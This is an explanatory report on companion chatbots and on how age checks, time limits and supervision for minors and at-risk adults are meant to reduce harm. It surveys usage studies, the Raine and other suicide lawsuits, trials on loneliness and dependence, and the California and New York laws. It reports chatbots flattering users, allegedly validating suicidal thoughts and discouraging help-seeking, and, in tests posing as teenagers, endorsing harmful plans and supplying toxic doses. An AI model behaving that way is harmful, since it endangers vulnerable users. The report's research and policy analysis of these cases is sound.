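# Age checks, session limits and supervision for minors and at-risk adults who use companion chatbots

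## What is a companion chatbot, and how can its use be restricted?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. People talk to these systems by text or voice, much as they would to a friend, mentor or partner. Since 2025, several American states and the larger chatbot companies have begun to restrict how minors and, less often, at-risk adults use them. These restrictions rely on age checks, time limits, and supervision by a parent or professional.

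### What makes a chatbot a companion

California wrote a similar definition into law in 2025 with SB 243. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the wording. A companion chatbot converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship across conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, not how the company markets it. The legislature exempted customer-service bots, workplace tools, video game characters and stand-alone voice speakers.

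Much of the effect comes from memory. A chatbot that retains details from earlier conversations spares the user from starting over each time. A persona adds to the effect by giving the chatbot a name and a character, and often a face and a voice. So does emotional language, in which the chatbot writes as "I" and expresses affection or concern. Some apps also send notifications to start conversations. Many language models are also sycophantic, meaning that they flatter and agree too readily, a tendency that develops when they are trained on human feedback.

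Character.AI, Replika and Nomi sell these features openly. Users of Character.AI have made millions of bots, according to a news report that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Some of these bots imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists, and one type plays "unrequited love". Replika grew out of an attempt to recreate a dead friend.

General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are marketed differently from companion chatbots but share many of their features. They write in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats, so the Assembly committee counts them as possible companion chatbots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". While testing its GPT-4o model, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested attachment to the model, including one who wrote,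 "This is our last day together."

Survey figures suggest that people use general assistants for companionship more than they use specialised apps. The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed American adults in May 2026 for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). It found that 27% of adult internet users had turned to a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven social or personal purposes. These include romantic chat and company when lonely, but also plain amusement, so 27% is a high estimate of companionship use. Of these users, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. Nearly a third considered their AI a friend. The survey does not show which chatbot people used for which purpose, but a law that covered only products sold as companions would probably miss most companionship use.

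### Minors and at-risk adults

A minor is a person under 18, unless a particular law sets another age. Age is a convenient criterion for lawmakers because it changes predictably and official documents record dates of birth. But it is a crude measure of vulnerability, since a rule for minors covers a steady 17-year-old and not a 19-year-old in crisis.

An at-risk adult is an adult whose state or circumstances, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dependence or isolation, make harm from chatbot use more likely. No document records that someone is at risk. The condition may come on within weeks and pass again, and the person may hide it or fail to recognise it. In written answers that the Imagining the Digital Future Center collected, one respondent described telling a chatbot about the depth of a depression while keeping up "a fake smile" for friends and family. Another valued AI as a place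 to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". This second answer suggests that some users may stop disclosing such feelings if the operator (the company that makes the chatbot available) has to act on what they disclose.

The number of at-risk adults who would pass an age check could be large. The Assembly committee cites a press report, based on OpenAI's own data, that roughly 560,000 of the company's weekly users may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Signs in a conversation do not amount to a diagnosis, and the figure does not show whether the chatbot contributed to the condition.

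### How many young people use them

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, an article for the news site 404 Media. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had used it for advice, and 82% had used it to look up information. These figures include young adults as well as minors.

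About 93% of the sample reported at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three in four of those who had used AI as a companion also had a close friend they could meet. Friendless teenagers with only a chatbot to talk to are therefore a minority of users at most, though perhaps the minority that matters most here. Users of AI companions reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the use came first. Attitudes also varied by country. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

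A second international survey, by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, found a similar share. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said they opened up to it more readily than to certain friends or family members.

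The best figures for younger children come from the United States. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports a survey by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, of a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. The share was 36% among 9-year-olds, 55% among 11-year-olds and 73% among 13-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

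These numbers cover all chatbot use, not just companionship. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, came closer to measuring companionship in a survey of 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17, which NPR covered in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. The survey found that 90% had used a chatbot, compared with 65% in the Common Sense survey, perhaps partly because Common Sense asked about free time. The same child often uses the same product for an essay and for comfort, so a measure that blocks the product takes away both.

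### The deaths and the lawsuits

The deaths of two teenagers did much to prompt legislators to act. Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI, died by suicide, and his death led to one of several lawsuits against the company. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from its chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI, which then announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's and receive a notice when its system detected acute distress.

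The deaths, the lawsuits and the companies' announcements are documented, but the chatbots' role in the deaths is disputed. The Raine complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. It quotes from the conversations, but the plaintiffs chose the passages, and even a complete transcript could not establish whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

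By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one from a Lebanese father over the death of his 15-year-old son, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court must decide whether the law can hold the company responsible, KQED reports in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). Not all the cases concern minors. An age check would not have protected a 23-year-old Texan on the Assembly committee's list, who spent four hours talking with ChatGPT in July 2025. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT encouraged his suicide during that conversation.

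State governments have also sued. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, Levy (2026) writes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better read as one set of accusations than as eight separate investigations.

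Legislators acted before the courts reached verdicts. California's Adam's Law is named after Raine, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on companion chatbots and children two weeks after the eight states sued.

### Three kinds of measure

**Age checks.** Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Age verification relies on a document or an authoritative record. Age estimation uses software to judge age from a physical feature, usually the face. Age inference uses behaviour or account data, such as what a user writes about; OpenAI calls its version age prediction. The phone's operating system or app store can also send the app an age signal, which gives the user's age bracket. Every method wrongly passes some minors as adults and wrongly restricts some adults as minors. Making the same check stricter usually reduces the number of minors it passes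 but increases the number of adults it restricts.

An age check sorts users by age but doesn't protect minors by itself. The operator can then refuse them access, offer them a more restricted version of the chatbot, or apply another measure, such as a session limit or supervision.

**Time limits.** A session limit caps continuous or daily use and ends or blocks the conversation when the user reaches it. A break reminder is a milder measure that suggests a pause, or repeats that the chatbot is not human, while the conversation stays open. SB 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. The June 2026 version of the later bill, SB 1119, would have set session limits for children of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, which only a parent could change. In the Common Sense survey, young people who had used AI the previous day had spent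 about an hour on it. A two-hour cap would therefore restrict heavy users but not a typical day's use, which may well be what its drafters wanted.

**Supervision.** A parent can supervise a minor through linked accounts, which let the parent change settings or receive alerts. For both minors and at-risk adults, the usual minimum is a crisis protocol, the operator's procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Stronger supervision would involve a professional, such as a therapist who knows about the chatbot use or a trained reviewer who reads flagged conversations.

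### From a restriction to less harm

A restriction has to pass through four links before it reduces harm:

1. **Identification.** The operator recognises the user as someone the measure is for.
2. **Binding.** The measure constrains that user, who cannot simply dismiss it or open a second account.
3. **Change in use.** The user spends less time with chatbots overall, or uses them differently.
4. **Fall in harm.** The change removes something that was hurting the user.

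There is also a substitution condition: whatever the user does instead must not be worse.

The official minimum age of 13 does not reliably keep younger children out. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot. A child can enter a false year of birth or borrow a parent's account, and the operator then treats the child as an adult. The spring 2026 version of SB 1119 offered operators a choice between checking ages and applying most of the child protections to all users, according to the Senate committee. The second option avoids the need to identify children, but it also restricts adults.

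A session limit can be enforced and still fail to reduce harm. A 15-year-old who reaches a two-hour cap on one app might carry on in another, so the operator would record a drop in use even though the teenager's total use had not changed. Even if the cap does reduce total use, it does not prevent harm from a damaging exchange in the first ten minutes.

A measure helps only the users for whom all four links hold. If each link holds for four in five of the users who reach it, the measure helps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the people it is for. Even this figure may overstate the benefit, because the users most attached to a chatbot are likely to try hardest to get round a restriction, and some of them are among those at greatest risk.

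In the Gallup survey, six in ten young people said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, so if their chatbot use is restricted, they may turn to TikTok as easily as to a friend. Among the adults in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey who used AI for social or personal purposes, 36% would not miss talking to it about personal matters, and 24% would miss it a lot. Most users would therefore lose little under a restriction. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on AI to meet social needs. For a person in that position, the alternative may be no conversation at all.

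## Do companion chatbots harm vulnerable users, and does longer use make it worse?

Time limits are based on the assumption that harm grows with use, and age gates on the assumption that minors fare worse than adults with the same chatbot. Since 2025, researchers have tested the first assumption in several trials and year-long surveys, nearly all with adults. Nobody appears to have compared minors with adults directly.

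### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults with an average age of 40 talked to ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. The trial tested OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and four of the paper's eleven authors worked at the company.

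The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of chatbot mode and conversation type. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Their conversations were open-ended or followed a daily prompt, which was either personal (what are you most grateful for?) or non-personal (how did historical events shape technology?). Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

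The assigned conditions made only small differences. After controlling for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice mode ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot, contrary to the expectation that intimacy increases dependence.

The trial's comparison of light and heavy users is relevant to time limits. Participants who spent more time per day with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and showed more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The link was largest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk, and whatever made someone talk longer may also have made that person lonelier. Loneliness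 fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

Participants in the trial also used the chatbot for far less than the two-hour daily cap in the June 2026 version of SB 1119. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day on it, and the heaviest user spent 28. Even if the link were causal, the trial would provide little evidence about the effects of two hours of daily use.

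Averages may also hide the people of most concern. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

### Do lonely people simply use chatbots more?

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone. Of its 1,000 users, 200 are lonely and 800 are not. Lonely people have more reason to look for company, so half of them become heavy users, compared with one in eight of the others.

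| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Light users | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 chatbot users are lonely, and heavy users are four times as likely to be lonely as light users, but only because lonely people use chatbots more. A researcher who surveyed them once might conclude that long sessions cause loneliness. Yet a strict session limit would turn all 1,000 into light users and still leave 200 of them lonely.

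Fang and colleagues measured loneliness at the start, which removes much of this problem but doesn't account for changes during the study. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and therefore talk to the chatbot more.

Surveys that follow the same people over time can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use rose also tended to feel more isolated four months later, so each may influence the other. However, the second pattern appeared only when the researchers measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure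 of social connection, loneliness still predicted chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted loneliness. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that major life events such as breakups did not lead to more chatbot use. This counts somewhat against the idea that people turn to chatbots after events such as a friend moving away. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

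In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults who had chosen to use Character.AI, a companion product, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and continued use was associated with lower wellbeing. The indirect effects of initial use on wellbeing, through continued use, were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers found no direct link between initial use and wellbeing a year later. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the association. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether chatbots had displaced friends or whether people with few friends had kept using chatbots. The most intensive users, for whom time limits are intended, were also less likely to return for the second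 survey.

### What happens when researchers change the use

The cleanest way to avoid reverse causation is to randomly assign some people to stop using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites, and the researchers paid participants for staying off them.

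Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, so the true effect could be smaller.

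This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes adults a little lonelier, but it gives little support for a daily cap. People who had used ChatGPT for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping (the interaction was 0.002, practically zero), though people who had held an account for longer did. Also, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they could no longer ask the chatbot. If chatbot use makes people lonelier by replacing exchanges like these, limiting only companionship use would not prevent most of the loneliness.

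In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour rather than the time people spent with it. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

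The warm versions made people more attached. On a 100-point scale, distress at parting was 6 points higher than with the cold versions, and the wish for future AI companionship was almost 6 points higher. Yet the researchers found no effect on emotional or social health. Participants assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Most worrying, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. The warm versions produced roughly one extra case of this for every 23 people.

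A smaller trial found less evidence of harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted daily with a companion chatbot for three weeks with people who played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that the trial had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks later.

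For most adults, a few weeks of use has a small effect or none that researchers can detect. These findings don't rule out harm to vulnerable users. Kirk and colleagues point out that they studied a general population, and a serious harm to one user in a thousand would barely change these averages.

### What users gain

Companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week, users kept feeling less lonely after each use. This short-term relief is consistent with the trials that found no lasting benefit, since a chatbot can make someone feel better for an evening without changing their circumstances. In the British trial, the warm versions also improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but the effect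 shrank over the month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that daily texting with a human peer reduces loneliness more than a chatbot does, but this is only an option for people who have a peer to text.

Being able to disclose problems to a chatbot may be a larger benefit, though nobody has measured it well. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) reports a national survey of Americans aged 12 to 21. About a fifth had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and roughly nine in ten of those had found it helpful. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that this group numbers about 8.2 million, 63% of whom had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way. Some of them may have told someone about the problem itself. Their ratings of the advice are also somewhat unreliable,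 because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. Still, a working age gate would cut off the minors in this group, and it is far from clear that they would ask a parent instead.

In an earlier Common Sense Media survey that CBS News covered, 33% of teenagers had discussed something serious with AI instead of with a person. Some of them would otherwise have talked to a friend, while others would have talked to no one. The survey cannot show which group is larger, and the value of a restriction depends heavily on that.

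Studies disagree about whether the most isolated people benefit from companion chatbots. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely, and that the difference was larger among those with fewer human connections. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that companion users with small social networks who sought emotional support had lower wellbeing. Both findings are correlations, and the Stanford one could arise because people with lower wellbeing are more likely to seek support from chatbots. The nearest evidence on isolated teenagers is *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*. Students who felt supported by a chatbot were less lonely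 at the next survey but more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety in turn predicted loneliness.

### Do minors fare worse than adults?

No published trial seems to have assigned people under 18 to use a companion chatbot, and an ethics board might well refuse one. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of research on adolescents, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) call the longitudinal evidence "especially limited". The study they discuss, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. This suggests that anxiety and depression lead to dependence rather than result from it. However, the journal received the paper in September 2023, so the adolescents were using much weaker systems than today's.

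The case for special protection therefore rests largely on what psychologists know about development. Mental disorders most often begin at around 14, when the brain regions that support self-control are still maturing. Teenagers are also still learning how to have difficult conversations. Ha and colleagues at Arizona State University warn of "relational displacement", in which a teenager who takes every quarrel to a chatbot gets less practice at settling them with people (ASU News, *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, 2026). Adults have usually had that practice already. The argument is plausible, but it concerns effects over years, and no study of chatbots has run long enough to test it.

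*I am here for you* (2025) describes an experiment in which 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 read transcripts of two chatbots, one that wrote like a friend and one that was open about being a machine. The friendly style appealed to the adolescents, especially those who were socially and emotionally vulnerable. But they were only reading transcripts, and their preference for the friendly style doesn't show that it harms them.

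Among adults, older participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were slightly more likely to become dependent, and older Character.AI users reported somewhat more companionship use a year later. These results can't be extended to 14-year-olds, but they suggest that vulnerability does not simply decline with age and that risk does not obviously drop at 18. On present evidence, distress and isolation look like better predictors of trouble than age.

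### When researchers pose as teenagers

Experiments on real minors are hard to justify, so several groups have tested chatbots by posing as minors. These tests measure what a chatbot writes but not what a child would do after reading it.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small pilot study, presented ten chatbots with six bad ideas each from fictional troubled teenagers. The chatbots endorsed the ideas almost a third of the time, and none opposed all six. The two companion chatbots endorsed 58% of the ideas and the eight therapy chatbots 25%, but with only two companions in the sample, this is weak evidence at best of a difference between the types. All ten responded appropriately to open talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity".

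*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including toxic doses of common medicines and a step-by-step suicide plan. The review also says that newer models handle direct statements such as "I want to end it" much better than older ones did, but that indirect hints remain harder for them.

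*Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports on four months of tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI by Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers. They concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support. Chatbots can respond better on other subjects. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, fictional adolescents kept asking how to lose weight fast, and the chatbots sympathised but explained why they advised against it.

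These rates describe particular products at particular times, so 44% should not be taken as today's failure rate. The testers also picked scenarios in which they expected failures, so the rates do not show how often an ordinary teenager gets a dangerous reply. None of the tests repeated the conversations with an adult persona, so they cannot show whether the failures are specific to minors, which matters when deciding whether to use an age gate. A chatbot that lists toxic doses for a 13-year-old would quite possibly list them for a suicidal 30-year-old too, in which case the remedy is to fix the reply for everyone.

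### Harm that accumulates and harm from a single exchange

Becoming dependent on a chatbot and losing touch with friends both take repeated use. In the British research, a separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation with the chatbot. A month later, they showed none of the added desire for AI companionship that the warm versions had produced in daily users. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern of use can be harmful even when every exchange in it is harmless. A time limit might prevent such harm, which a filter that checks messages one at a time would miss.

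A chatbot can provide a suicide method or endorse a delusion in a single reply. Milder effects can also come quickly. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. Trials are poorly suited to detecting the rare and serious cases. If one conversation in 10,000 led to a grave harm, a group of 1,506 people who each had one conversation would most likely include no cases. Total time matters for these harms only because more conversations bring more chances of a bad reply.

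Some harm may build up within one long conversation. A one-hour cap on each conversation would have interrupted the 23-year-old Texan's four hours with ChatGPT, had it applied to adults. A daily cap is less suited to dependence that grows over months, because someone who keeps to an hour a day can still use the same chatbot for years. Zhao and colleagues found that people with older accounts benefited more from stopping, but people who spent more minutes a day did not.

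## What do the laws and the main bills require?

California's newest chatbot law limits how long minors can talk to a companion chatbot, while New York's limits what the chatbot can write to them. Most other states with chatbot laws rely on reminders and crisis protocols. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted state laws in August. Governors have since signed at least two more, Adam's Law in California and S9051B in New York, bringing the total to at least 18 laws in 15 states. Legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills by November, according to a later edition of the tracker from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI.

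| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom the protections cover | Main requirements | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force; duties to minors end January 1, 2027 | Users the operator knows are minors; some duties cover everyone | Break reminders, crisis protocol, no sexually explicit content for minors | Injured users |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Signed September 10, 2026; main duties start July 1, 2027 | Minors, or everyone if the operator does not determine age | Time limits, memory off by default, 14 restricted behaviours, risk assessments, audits | Public prosecutors; harmed minors and their parents |
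| New York, AI companion law (S 3008C) | In force since November 5, 2025 | Everyone | Reminders every three hours, crisis protocol | Attorney general |
| New York, S9051B | Signed October 28, 2026; starts January 1, 2027 | Everyone the operator has not determined to be an adult | Twelve banned features | Attorney general |

### When the protections apply

SB 243 was the first chatbot law with protections designed for minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It required operators to disclose to minors that the chatbot was artificial, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, but only when the operator knew that the user was a minor. An operator could therefore avoid most of these duties by not asking users their age.

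Adam's Law requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page from a legislative tracking service. For apps, the operator mostly relies on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. Where no signal is available, as in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine age under the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed rules would accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen.

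Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties to known minors without delaying the deletion, so they appear to lapse on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin. During those six months, SB 243 would not require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit content. It would still require a crisis protocol and disclosure that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. Operators may keep the reminders and content measures anyway, since they will need similar safeguards by July.

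New York's S9051B treats every user as a possible minor. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an operator can offer the banned features only if it has used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't a minor and does not actually know that the user is one. If a permitted method wrongly identifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the operator can therefore lawfully offer the teenager the adult version, unless it knows the user is a minor.

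Until the attorney general's rules take effect, the law sets its own standards for age checks:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little information as is reasonable.
- An operator can accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor.
- Users must have more than one method to choose from, and at least one must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.
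- The operator can use the information only to determine age and must delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires otherwise.

Yanes (2026), in the Newsday article *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, described this as a duty to verify users' ages, but the prohibition is narrower. An operator that removed all twelve features for everyone, including adults, would have nothing to withhold from minors and, on a plain reading, no need to check anyone's age.

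The starting date is also in some doubt, but January 1, 2027 is much better supported than June 1. The enacted text and Levy's report both give January 1, while Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York's two laws use very different definitions. The 2025 law covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining what a user has told them, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. S9051B covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The law calls such a system a "covered AI companion" even if it doesn't offer companionship. ChatGPT almost certainly qualifies, and so would many homework tutors.

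S9051B has a narrow exemption for chatbots that a company offers solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance. It applies only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics, which is a hard condition to meet for a product built on a general language model. A bank might lose the exemption, for example, if a customer could persuade its help bot to write a poem. Systems that businesses use internally are exempt without having to meet this condition.

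California's definition, which Adam's Law keeps from SB 243, lies between New York's two. Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general assistants as well as products sold as companions. A simple tool for practising French verbs probably can't meet a user's social needs, so it would not be covered. Adam's Law also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff.

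In California, operators that exclude minors have far fewer duties. They must determine users' ages and publish how they do it, but they avoid the risk assessments, time limits and audits. Character.AI chose to exclude minors in 2025, before this law existed, and smaller companies may now find exclusion cheaper than building a version for teenagers. If so, the law could reduce the number of chatbots open to minors even though it permits minors to use them.

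### New York's twelve features

S9051B applies to design features that, at any point in a conversation, do any of the following:

1. Suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional human, is alive or has human emotions.
2. State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them.
3. Present output as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals.
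4. Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy.
5. Ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or comment on them beyond a direct response.
6. Use health information or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.
7. Deceive minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine without feelings.
8. Simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation.
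9. Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse, including any unlawful use.
10. Encourage secrecy about the chatbot, self-isolation or not seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults.
11. Optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.
12. Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

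Few people would defend the features in the last four items. The first eight are more contentious because they include things people ordinarily do in conversation. The first item, read literally, would stop a chatbot from playing Sherlock Holmes to help a 15-year-old with English homework.

The flattery rule in the original New York State Senate text covered output that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety. The final version drops the comparison with safety, so harmless praise might also break the rule. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The remark might encourage a frightened child to keep talking to someone, or it might count as prohibited flattery.

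The memory rule is also stricter than a twelve-hour limit alone. It covers anything personal from a previous session, even one that ended ten minutes ago, so the twelve-hour limit matters only within a single very long session. The law does not define a session. Brinsa repeats another of the forum's examples, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child, although the law does not restrict storing such information.

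The evidence for banning relationship features is mixed. Based on the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, New York's rules could weaken attachment without making most users measurably better off. The rules on suicide and secrecy address serious harm more directly.

### What California requires

California limits both the use of companion chatbots and the chatbots' behaviour. From July 2027, an operator that admits minors must, by default, cap sessions and daily use, turn off push notifications and generally turn off memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these defaults. Users aged 16 or 17 can continue stored conversations if the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

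The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. Several resemble New York's features, such as claiming to be human, encouraging self-harm and discouraging a minor from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns. More specific ones include expressing romantic interest in a minor, claiming a special understanding of them, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, suggesting that they need to return often, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

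California's wording allows more ordinary conversation than S9051B's. Its flattery rule covers only excessive praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot could presumably congratulate a student on a good essay. An operator that tests its chatbot and fixes the faults it finds can also argue that it took reasonable measures, even if the chatbot sometimes fails. S9051B has no equivalent wording. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether one unexpected reply could make an operator liable, because the bill applies to features that do something "at any point" in a conversation.

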